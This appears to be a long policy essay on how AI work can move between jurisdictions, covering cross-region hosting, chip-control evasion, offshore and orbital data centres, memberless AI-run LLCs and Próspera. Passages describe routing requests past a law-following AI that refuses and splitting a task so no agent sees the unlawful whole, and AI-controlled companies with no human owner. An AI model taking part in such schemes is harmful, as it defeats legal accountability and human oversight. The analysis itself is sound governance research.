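A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which takes roughly two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Copying 80 terabytes of training data over the same connection takes about a week. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who instead carried 80 terabytes from Beijing to Malaysia in suitcases, each packed with 15 hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, and they planned to take the finished model home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases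 full of hard drives* reports that the trip took several months to prepare.

A model's parameters are easy to copy to another country, but only for someone who has them. Frontier providers keep theirs secret, so customers can use these models only where the provider chooses to run them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can copy the model to a server in any country.

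### Hosting, routing and subcontracting

The simplest technique is to run the same model in another region. Microsoft lets its cloud customers choose between a single region, a zone covering the US or the EU, and any region in the world. With the worldwide option, stored data stays in place while the processing moves. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has also let customers send work for Claude Sonnet 4 to regions worldwide since September 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). AWS charges about 10% less for this than for keeping the work within one part of the world.

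According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the default setting for its newer models is "global", and processing only in the United States costs 10% more. A firm that leaves the settings alone may therefore have its work done abroad without having considered it. Providers offer these settings mainly for customers whose rules require data to stay in one place. They aren't much use for finding a permissive country, since Anthropic offers only these two choices.

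An AI that followed the law of its server's location would have trouble if its work could be processed anywhere in the world. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that the system checking a customer's permissions records the destination as "unspecified". A log shows where the work was done only afterwards, which is too late for an agent deciding whether it may do the work.

A firm can also route each request separately. Many firms already use a small program called a router to send easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. A router could also use a table of which state permits which task, or try one model after another until one complies. It would skip a law-following AI that refused, and because it only forwards requests, it would not judge whether they were legal. How well this works depends on whether a model that complies is good enough for the task.

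Contracting the work to a foreign affiliate takes more paperwork. The lender sets up a subsidiary in State B, and the subsidiary runs the agent and sells the scores back to the lender. The agent's principal is now a company in State B. This resembles selling a patent to an Irish subsidiary that does no real work, although the lender's subsidiary might do some.

### An agent that sees only its own step

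The most troublesome technique for law-following AI is splitting a task so that each step is lawful where it is done. Suppose State A bans lenders from using health data in credit decisions and State B does not. A lender's agent in A collects applications and sends them to the lender's subsidiary in B. A second agent, in B, matches the applicants with their pharmacy purchase records and returns a score from 0 to 100 for each. A third agent, in A, rejects everyone who scores below 40.

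The first agent sees a routine file transfer, the second does something B allows, and the third sees only a score. Whether the lender has broken the law depends on how A wrote the law. If it bans only the processing of health data inside A, the lender has found a gap that A will have to close. If it bans any use of health data in a credit decision, the lender has broken it, because the score is based on health data. In that case, the combined actions of three law-following agents broke the law, even though none of them would have knowingly done so.

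*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. It concludes that a provider's first task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. In the example, only the lender has such a list. Even a provider that controls where its own model runs may not know the rest of this information. Anthropic warns that its US-only setting does not cover connected services such as Slack, which process data on their own machines.

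The third agent could still ask what went into the score. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so an agent working for one would ordinarily need to know. If one agent planned the whole job, it would see everything and could refuse. A lender that expected a refusal could have a person plan the job and give each agent only its part.

### Chinese companies and American chips

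The best-documented case of moving AI work to escape a law is the training of Chinese models in South-East Asia. The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until November 2026 the controls covered only shipments of chips, and The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains that this left Chinese companies free to rent time on the same chips abroad.

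The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models abroad in data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. "It's all legally compliant", a data centre operator in Singapore said. Jacobs notes in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that a Biden-era rule would have closed this gap, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 before its full restrictions took effect. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

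On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). They also need a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies that are Chinese-owned or have their headquarters in China, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. Reports differ on the rule's effective date. The Korea Times reports that it took effect at once, Business Standard gives 19 November, and The Straits Times gives 90 days after official publication.

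The old controls depended on where a chip was, so a Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips elsewhere. The new controls also depend on who owns the customer and where it has its headquarters, which are much harder to change. Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, however. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are considering getting access through local entities in the US and Europe "without obvious ties to China", though industry insiders call this risky and doubt it would provide enough computing power.

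A law-following AI would have had no reason to refuse to arrange the 2025 leases, but it should refuse to help disguise a Chinese customer once the new rule applies. The United States took four years to make this change to its law, even though it was watching the companies involved closely.

### Whether AI makes work more mobile

Shipping containers made transport so cheap that manufacturers could move their factories to wherever costs were lowest. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* considers whether AI will make mental work similarly easy to move. Firms' headquarters, managers and need to sell in large markets tie them to particular places, but AI agents can move between data centres. The article argues that if agents do a growing share of the work, perhaps one day all of it in some firms, firms will have more choice of jurisdiction and will locate where computing power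 is plentiful, electricity is cheap and the rules are light.

The article uses science as its example. If AI systems could design experiments as well as the best scientists, a laboratory would no longer need to be near a great university, because an AI could guide less skilled staff through the physical work over a headset. But existing laboratories have the know-how and equipment, and the article presents this shift as a general tendency, not a forecast.

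AI mainly affects the condition for leaving by lowering the cost of moving (M). A bank with 200 credit analysts might pay $50,000 each to relocate or replace them, or $10 million in all, while a bank whose AI agents do the same work might only need to change a setting. The profit a bank would lose by giving up its customers (L) stays the same, so AI does little to help firms escape rules that depend on where the customers are.

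Several things still hold the work in place:

- **Power and chips.** Work can move only to data centres with spare capacity, and these take years to build. Europe has too few large ones and too little power generation, according to Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, whom The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes. The states that host data centres gain some of the hold over firms that states with skilled workers lose.
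- **Delay.** Light in a glass fibre takes over a tenth of a second to go from London to Singapore and back. This doesn't matter for a loan application, but it does for a phone conversation or for share trading.
- **Data.** Chinese companies may not send private data out of the country. The Irish Times notes that a model they customise with a local client's data must therefore be trained in China, even though the better chips are abroad.
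- **Banks.** After the November rule, bankers began to reconsider loans to a Singapore company that was buying Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, Hindustan Times reports. A lender may hesitate over a scheme long before a court rules on it.
- **Staff.** Somebody has to repair the servers, sign the contracts and answer the regulator.

A firm can get around most of these obstacles for routine office work, which needs few chips and isn't hurt by a one-second delay. Training a leading model abroad is harder, as the Chinese companies are finding.

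### Threats to leave Europe

AI companies have threatened to leave the EU more often than they have left it. OpenAI warned in May 2023 that it might leave, but about two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had no plans to go. Meta told investors in early 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not lawfully send users' data to the United States. It stayed even after the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion over those transfers in May 2023. *Europe Regulated Itself Out of the AI Race*, from Tech Trenches, an opinion newsletter hostile to EU regulation, points out that no large company fined under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has left.

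According to the same newsletter, 40 of the 147 European start-ups that were founded between 2008 and 2021 and reached a value of $1 billion moved to the United States. Young companies have fewer customers to lose by moving, and they also go where the investors are, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

Withholding products is more common than moving work abroad. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% in the EU. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo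 (2026) summarises the report as finding that the GDPR accounted for most of these and that there was no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any.

Most of these companies kept selling other models in Europe while they held one back. They were probably waiting for legal certainty. The report found no publicly released model that was delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. The figures can't show how companies will respond to the AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began only in August 2026.

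### Services blocked in one country

When a state blocks an AI service, its residents may still reach it by connecting through another country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Many of the programmers had presumably used such tools to regain access to ChatGPT.

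A model can remain available after a regulator blocks the company that made it. In January 2025 the Italian authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's R1 model was open-weight, and Microsoft and Amazon began offering it from their own data centres that week.

A block by the developer's own government is much harder to escape. In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide, according to The Decoder. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) covered the reaction by 13 June. Connecting through another country would not have restored access, because Anthropic was not running the models for anyone.

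### Data centres at sea

In 2000 a company called HavenCo tried to escape national laws by opening a data centre on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose occupants claim it is an independent state. It offered to host almost anything, attracted few customers and closed in 2008. Britain had extended its territorial waters to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put the fort inside them, and HavenCo relied on companies ashore for its internet connection.

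The data centres that have operated at sea have been close to shore, and their owners put them there to cool the servers. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020 as an experiment. A Chinese company has operated a commercial data centre off the island of Hainan since 2023. That year, the artist Sterling Crispin made a website advertising a fictional barge full of AI chips in international waters as beyond the reach of AI regulation.

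A data centre on a barge would have to be far from shore to escape the coastal state's jurisdiction. That state's law applies within 12 nautical miles of its coast. Out to 200 nautical miles, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also gives it exclusive authority over artificial islands and over structures built for economic purposes. On the high seas, a floating data centre registered as a ship would be subject to its flag state's law. It would need its own power and a satellite link or very long cable, the other end of which would be in some state's territory.

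### Data centres in orbit

The plans for data centres in orbit are larger, but almost none have been carried out. Starcloud, a start-up backed by Nvidia, launched the first data-centre satellite in late 2025, according to Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026). It was a small test craft with a single advanced Nvidia chip. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres, and POWER, an energy magazine, reports that Starcloud has applied to launch 88,000. Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction* counts four such applications, all under review. Reviews take at least a year, and Mondaq's *Bringing Order To Orbit* says the industry has not yet shown that the idea is feasible.

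A satellite remains subject to national law in orbit, even though orbit belongs to no state. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. Registration resembles a ship's flag, but the rules on who may grant it are stricter. Under a later convention, only a launching state can register a satellite, which means a state that launches it, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility. A firm could still set up a subsidiary in a small, permissive state and have that state arrange the launch.

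A company that moved its AI work into orbit would escape less regulation than it might expect. *Not Just Science Fiction* points out that the GDPR applies to the companies it covers wherever they process data, and that the American CLOUD Act reaches data a provider controls wherever the provider stores it. A lender that scored applications in orbit would still have to follow the law where its borrowers live.

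Supervision is the weaker point for data centres in orbit. Mondaq's *When Satellites Think For Themselves* argues that AI governance has relied on physical location, and asks how anyone can verify compliance in a data centre they cannot reach. The space treaties were written when a few states launched a few objects. They now cover more than 14,000 active satellites, most of them owned by one company, according to a paper by Muhammad Rabeet Ali presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026). Inspectors on the ground would have to rely on the operator's records, as they would for servers in another country.

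## Companies with no human members

People owned and ran all the firms in the earlier examples, even those that moved their registration, servers or contracts. Courts could question those people, and prosecutors could charge them. American law may also allow a company with no people in it, run entirely by software. Such a company could move to another state without anyone telling it to, and neither state would have an owner or director to punish.

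### Why an AI would need a company

Software cannot own a bank balance or bind anyone to a contract because the law treats it as property, as LoPucki explains in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). A company can do both, and can sue and be sued. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to increasingly use contracts and courts. For example, an agent doing market research might buy data and demand a refund if the seller failed to deliver it. The refund would belong to the person or firm the agent worked for, but if the agent controlled its own company, the company would own the refund and the agent would decide how to spend it.

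The law professor Shawn Bayern suggested this use of company law in 2014. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* gives the example of software that operates vending machines. The software would hire someone to install and stock each machine, check that they had done so, and pay them in Bitcoin, which requires no bank account.

### How the last person leaves

Bayern's method relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. Its owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

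1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the computers the AI runs on and any rights in its software.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

Lawyers mainly dispute whether an LLC can continue without members. Under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, and New York's law allows 180 days. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that both periods are defaults that an operating agreement can change.

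Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes that LLC statutes allow a company without people. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he argues that a company there stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. He adds that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run the company, and that courts would reject a company with no people as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

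Bayern replies that courts do not let a definition override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules allow an LLC to continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Even an LLC that has to dissolve continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

Bayern also proposes a way around the objection. The founder could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would have the one member that New York's definition requires. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies but accepts that the two-company arrangement would work. Alternatively, the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no. The company would have human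 members, but none of them could control it.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these arrangements. Only one state would have to accept them, because under the internal affairs rule other states would normally defer to the state where the company was formed. A court might also find out too late to do much. Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. By the time the neighbours discover who owns it, the house is worth $390,000, and a judge who dissolved the company would have to decide who gets it. That difficulty is a good reason not to unravel old transactions, but it doesn't show that a state should let such companies form.

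### LoPucki's warning and the replies

LoPucki expects companies run by software to do best in crime, because they have no body to imprison and no fear of capture, and they can copy themselves to another country. He also thinks competition between states for company registrations would stop governments from banning them, since founders would register elsewhere and a state with a ban would lose their fees. In his view, this competition leads to no meaningful regulation, because companies that can choose their regulator will choose the least demanding one.

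To test Delaware's requirements, he filed the 2016 annual report of a corporation that had no directors. The online form did not require him to name one, and the state still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. If a state did start asking questions, a company could form a second company elsewhere, transfer its assets to that company and dissolve, without physically moving anything.

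LoPucki's critics disagree about what follows from this:

- **The harm matters more than the legal form.** Bayern points out that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve a company run by software. People already use ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive houses, and lawmakers respond to that abuse without calling the LLC itself absurd.
- **Ordinary companies are already like this.** Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) notes that corporations already show much of the behaviour LoPucki fears, such as ruthless self-interest.
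- **Ownership could make AIs easier to deter.** *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 article by Arbel and colleagues, proposes an "A-corp" that humans own and AIs run. The AIs would need the company's money to pursue their goals, so the risk of losing it in a lawsuit would influence them.
- **Some types of company could stay closed to AI.** *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* observes that the managers of a corporation must be human, while other firms may have a company as manager. It would let AIs manage only private firms that are not corporations.

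LoPucki disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about whether losing assets would deter software. LoPucki describes software that sacrifices itself freely, so fines do not deter it. Arbel and colleagues' proposal for A-corps assumes that an AI has stable goals and needs property to pursue them. An A-corp also has a human owner whom a court can find, unlike Bayern's company.

LoPucki's prediction that states will not act is questionable for now. Delaware rewrote its law to keep companies that pay large annual taxes, but companies without members bring states almost no revenue, so a state would lose little by banning them. That could change if such companies became common.

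### Laws for organisations run partly by software

Some states have laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool money and make decisions through votes and programs recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. These programs, called smart contracts, run automatically when their conditions are met. Most are far simpler than an AI agent, but laws that let them manage a company come closest to allowing Bayern's idea.

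Wyoming passed the best-known of these laws in 2021. It allowed an "algorithmically managed" company, provided that someone could update its smart contracts. The legislature's 2022 amendment dropped that category. Under the current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*, the members manage the company, either alone or together with smart contracts. Tennessee's 2022 law kept the choice between management by members and management by smart contract.

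The Marshall Islands, which also runs one of the largest ship registers, had recognised decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) by February 2022, according to Winston & Strawn (2022). Global Law Experts, a legal directory, reports that DAOs there must name at least one beneficial owner, a person who ultimately owns or controls the organisation. Arxsetup, a firm that sells company formations, claims that they need no director because the smart contract is the manager.

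| Legal form | Can software manage it? | Who it needs | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO company | Only together with members | Members and a registered agent | Its smart contracts and how far they manage it |
| Wyoming non-profit association | Yes, as far as its own rules allow | At least 100 members | Nothing in order to form |
| Tennessee DAO company | Yes, if its founding document provides for it | A registered agent | Its founding document |
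| Marshall Islands DAO company | Yes, according to Arxsetup | A registered agent and a named beneficial owner | Its owners and a summary of its smart contracts |

A company can be a member of another company, so two Wyoming DAO companies could perhaps own each other. Wyoming's rule that smart contracts must be open to updating is a better safeguard because it stops a founder from locking in one version of the software, but it does not require a human to make the updates. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic that examined whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO. The clinic studied the legal question rather than running such a company.

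Few organisations used these forms at first. Kramer Levin, a law firm, counted fewer than five registrations in Tennessee in July 2022. Wyoming had the most, but none of the best-known DAOs had registered in any of the three states the firm looked at. Fortune (2024) reports that Wyoming's 2021 law failed to attract DAOs, partly because a new federal law required LLCs to report their owners and some DAOs have hundreds of thousands of members around the world. Wyoming's 2024 non-profit form was meant to solve this. *The Wyoming DUNA and the Future of DAO Legal Frameworks* (Lawrence and Peltz, 2025) notes that many founders had turned to the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Panama or Liechtenstein. Wyde, an industry newsletter, reports that Alabama and West Virginia adopted Wyoming's non-profit form in 2026.

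### Laws against AI personhood

Other states, by contrast, deny legal personhood to AI. A 2022 Idaho law bars granting it to AI in the state, and a 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognising it. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, examines the reasons behind these laws.

The Idaho and Utah laws would do little against Bayern's company. The AI would not claim to be a person, since the LLC would own the property and sign the contracts, and both states recognise LLCs from other states. A judge might treat the LLC as a disguise for the AI, but neither law requires this. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address such companies more directly by barring AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, but Ohio would usually leave a Wyoming company's choice of managers to Wyoming law.

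### Naming the owners

A state can enforce a ban on companies without people only if it can tell which companies have people. In 2018 LoPucki cited an estimate that a federal bill on ownership disclosure had a 1% chance of passing. A version of the bill, the Corporate Transparency Act, became law in January 2021 and required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. A company with nobody in control could not have completed the report truthfully.

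In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the duty to report their owners. The duty now covers only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state. A Marshall Islands company that opens an office in Ohio may have to report its owners, while a Wyoming company that opens one there does not. The exemption also removed one of the reasons DAOs had for avoiding American LLCs.

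Firms that form companies are supposed to check their clients' identities, but have not done so reliably. LoPucki describes an experiment in which researchers led by J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman formed a Nevada company and opened an account for it at one of the five largest US banks, providing only an unnotarised scan of a driving licence with an old address. These tests are more than a decade old, so banks and formation firms may be stricter now.

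### AI-run businesses so far

The best-known businesses run by AI still depend on people. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with suppliers, and the shop lost money. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves. Claude owned nothing, and Anthropic and Andon Labs were responsible for the shop.

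In a later phase, an employee offered to sell the shop a large quantity of onions at a fixed price, for delivery months later. The agents running the shop favoured the deal until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. An agent also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In both cases the agents failed to recognise that a law applied, rather than intending to break it, and people were there to notice.

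Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, received large gifts of cryptocurrency from its followers in 2024. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, set up a non-profit foundation to manage its assets. The foundation is a legal entity run by people, so the chatbot itself does not own the assets. However, an AI could already control a company without outsiders knowing.

### How far such a company escapes

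Suppose a memberless Wyoming LLC lends money to people in State A, which requires a human to review rejected applications. The LLC has to obey that rule like any other lender. State A can seize whatever the LLC owns there and, as LoPucki accepts, can make compliance a condition of doing business. It could refuse a lending licence until a named person took responsibility for the company, or stop its courts from enforcing the company's loans, which would hurt a lender badly. LoPucki notes that governments rarely use these powers against foreign companies, and usually just ask them to register, name an agent and pay a fee.

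Banks and registered agents can also require a company to name a human in charge. Since 2018, US banks have had to identify the main owners of most company customers and one person with significant responsibility for managing each company. The memberless LLC has no such person. Arxsetup says that DAOs typically appoint a human to sign for bank accounts, and it offers to supply stand-in directors. A registered agent could refuse to act for a company that will not name a human in charge, although another agent might accept it. The company could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, as Bayern suggested, but it would find few borrowers who want loans in Bitcoin.

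A company with no human members mainly escapes penalties aimed at people, such as imprisoning a director or banning an owner from the industry. A state could still fine it, but the company might move its money to another company before the state imposed the fine. If the company ignored a lawsuit, a court could rule against it without a hearing, but the plaintiff would still have to find assets to seize.

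The human owner of an ordinary company can have second thoughts, respond to public anger or die, but a memberless LLC would go on following its founder's instructions. It could also spend its profits on political campaigns, as American companies have a constitutional right to do. LoPucki expects that companies run by software could use this right, perhaps anonymously, to oppose laws against themselves. Kulveit and colleagues worry about economies that no longer need people, and a memberless LLC would not need people even as owners.

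### Whose law it would follow

Some of these dangers would be smaller if the AI in charge followed the law. It would refuse to invent a manager for the bank's form, so it would have to hire a real one or do without an account. It would also have to form a view on the dispute between Bayern and Scherer, because if Scherer is right, its own company should be winding up.

Law-following AI is supposed to refuse illegal orders, but an AI running a company with no human members receives no orders after the founder leaves. The company is its principal, and the AI itself sets the company's goals. Only the limits on using illegal means to pursue those goals would still constrain it.

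Some rules for choosing which law an AI follows also stop working when a company has no human members. The AI has no user whose location could determine the law. If the law depended on where the company was incorporated or where the server was, the AI could change that law itself, without a principal asking it to. The law of the place where the affected people are would again be the hardest to escape.

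Under that rule, the memberless lender would have to follow State A's requirement for human review. Because it has no members or staff, it would need to hire a reviewer, who would take pay and instructions from the software whose decisions they were supposed to check.

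## Charter cities and special zones

A company without members still depends on some state's company law. A few governments have let investors write much of the law for a piece of land. A firm in such a place could help draft the rules that its own AI agents follow.

### Four kinds of zone

Most special zones make only modest changes to the law. An ordinary free zone lowers taxes and customs duties for the firms inside it and leaves most other law in place. The Cayman Islands' *Special Economic Zones Law (2017 Revision)* (2017) treats such a zone as outside the islands, but firms there still need a trade certificate.

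Some zones have their own courts and commercial law. The Dubai International Financial Centre, which opened in 2004, has English-language courts that apply its own civil and commercial rules, but United Arab Emirates criminal law still applies. In a privately governed town, a company runs the local administration, writes many of the rules and charges for the service. Advocates often call these places charter cities, a broader term that the economist Paul Romer popularised for new cities with their own laws.

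A data embassy is a data centre where a foreign state's law applies by agreement with the host. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

### How Honduras created Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-documented attempt at private government. *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article on the Italian activist website PeaceLink, recounts how the Honduran Supreme Court struck down an earlier scheme in October 2012. Congress removed four of the judges that December, and in January 2013 it passed a constitutional amendment allowing a similar scheme. The new zones became known as ZEDEs, from the Spanish for "employment and economic development zones".

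The investors' pleading in a later case, Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), describes how the zones worked. Creating one normally required a two-thirds vote in Congress and a local plebiscite. Sparsely populated areas on the Caribbean coast needed neither, and a landowner there could add land to a zone by a declaration before a notary. Honduras Próspera and its affiliates had added 1,006 acres by January 2022.

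A committee of 21 people supervised the zones. The president appointed the first members, Congress confirmed them, and the committee then filled its own vacancies. It appointed each zone's chief executive, choosing from the promoter's nominees in sparsely populated areas. Honduras Próspera planned to make money by developing land and by selling "governance-as-a-service" to residents.

The ZEDE law kept the zones under national law on defence, foreign relations, elections and identity documents. The national criminal code also applied unless Congress approved a replacement. A firm that used an AI agent in Próspera to commit fraud would therefore have committed a crime under Honduran law. Próspera wrote its own rules on tax, labour, land, contracts and industry, which now run to more than 4,000 pages.

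### Choosing a regulator

A business in a regulated industry, such as health, finance or construction, had three options, which Próspera's *Agriculture, Construction, Food Industry* sets out:

1. It could operate under American-style common law alone. It would then owe three times the damages for any injury, and its owners, directors and officers would be personally liable up to a limit.
2. It could follow the regulations of Honduras or an approved foreign country as if it were operating there, and state this in its contracts.
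3. It could write its own regulations and ask the zone's council to adopt them.

The second option lets a firm change its regulator by giving notice, without moving anything. The third lets a firm draft its own regulation. According to Próspera's *Petition for Optimal Regulation*, a firm that follows its draft in good faith is exempt from triple damages while the council considers it. A law-following AI working for that firm could then be following rules that its principal wrote and nobody had yet approved. Few financial firms seem to have used this option, since Próspera's *Finance, Insurance Industry* lists only one self-designed regulation as adopted.

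Insurers in Próspera are meant to provide much of the oversight that inspectors provide elsewhere. Every resident needs a background check and minimum liability cover, according to Próspera's *Health Industry*. According to Próspera's *Insurance Explained*, the basic policy for regulated firms must pay awards made by the Próspera Arbitration Center, and the insurer must pass half its liability on to a reinsurer. An insurer that thought a firm's AI too dangerous could raise the premium or refuse cover. The Charter Cities Institute's *Prospera, ZEDE Legislation and More* is sympathetic to this idea in theory, on the grounds that people behave better when they bear the costs of their actions.

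Whether firms bear those costs depends on how many victims claim successfully. If an injury costs a victim H and the chance of a successful claim is p, a firm under the first option can expect to pay 3pH, which covers the full harm only if at least one victim in three succeeds. A patient whom a clinic's AI has overdosed knows whom to blame, but a borrower in Ohio whom an AI in Próspera has wrongly rejected may never learn that an AI was involved. If one such borrower in fifty won, the lender would pay for about 6% of the harm.

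The zone's administrators also have considerable discretion. Próspera ZEDE's *GSP Standards of Care under the RCLC for the Construction Industry* (2025) lets the company that runs local services exempt a builder from any of its construction standards "at its sole discretion".

### The repeal and the investors' claim

Xiomara Castro won the Honduran presidency in 2021 on a promise to end the country's special zones, known as ZEDEs. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law and also voted to remove the zones from the constitution. Deloitte's *Legal Alert* (2024) explains that the constitutional change needed a second vote in the next legislature, which closed without holding one.

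On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled both the amendment and the law unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous on that point but voted eight to seven to annul the zones from the beginning, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, so under Honduran law the zones never validly existed. The investors say that Castro's government had packed the court.

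Honduras Próspera had by then taken the state to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. It announced a claim for $10.7 billion in December 2022. Progressive International, a left-wing campaign network that opposes the claim, put that sum at two-thirds of the planned 2023 national budget.

The claim rests partly on a promise in the ZEDE law that investors would keep their rights for at least ten years after a repeal. The investors also claim fifty years of protection through a kind of jurisdiction shopping among treaties. A treaty between Honduras and Kuwait guarantees the zones' legal stability for that long, and a trade agreement with the United States requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than other foreign investors. Because the investors are American companies, they say they are entitled to the Kuwaiti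 terms.

In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's objection that the investors should have tried Honduran courts first (Law360, *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim*, 2025). The investors have since cut the claim to $1.63 billion. Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. Her successor, Nasry Asfura, brought Honduras back on 16 August 2026. An arbitration specialist quoted in El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026) expects an award in 2028.

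The change of government has not revived the zones, which "remain legally void" according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). In September 2026 the state's lawyers accused two people linked to Próspera of treason and usurping public office, after one allegedly swore in the other as the zone's "civil prosecutor". Honduras Próspera, which is not a party to that complaint, offered talks in response. The first stage would establish which rules now apply to the company's investment, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The state's chief lawyer is open to conciliation but says he must enforce the ruling. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that firms in the zone still operate, but without the legal framework that attracted them.

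A law-following AI at a Próspera clinic would have to settle that question before its next task. The zone's authority came entirely from Honduran law, so the agent should probably follow ordinary Honduran health rules and disregard the regulations its principal had selected. The company could reply that the ruling also protects investments made in good faith. An agent that only looked up the zone's published code would find thousands of pages of rules and might miss that Honduras's highest court had annulled their legal basis.

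### Proposals that matter for AI

As a candidate in March 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to charter up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land. Two years later, Wired reported that a lobby group with links to Próspera was drafting legislation that would let companies in these cities run drug trials or build nuclear reactors without the usual prior approval from federal agencies. Congress had passed no such law by the end of 2025.

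The federal government holds most of its western land much as any other owner would, so state law generally applies there. Congress could override state law, or a state could cede its authority over the land, as states have done for some military bases. Laws that a state passes after ceding land generally do not apply on it, so a warehouse on such land in California might not be subject to SB 947, the state's rule on automated dismissals.

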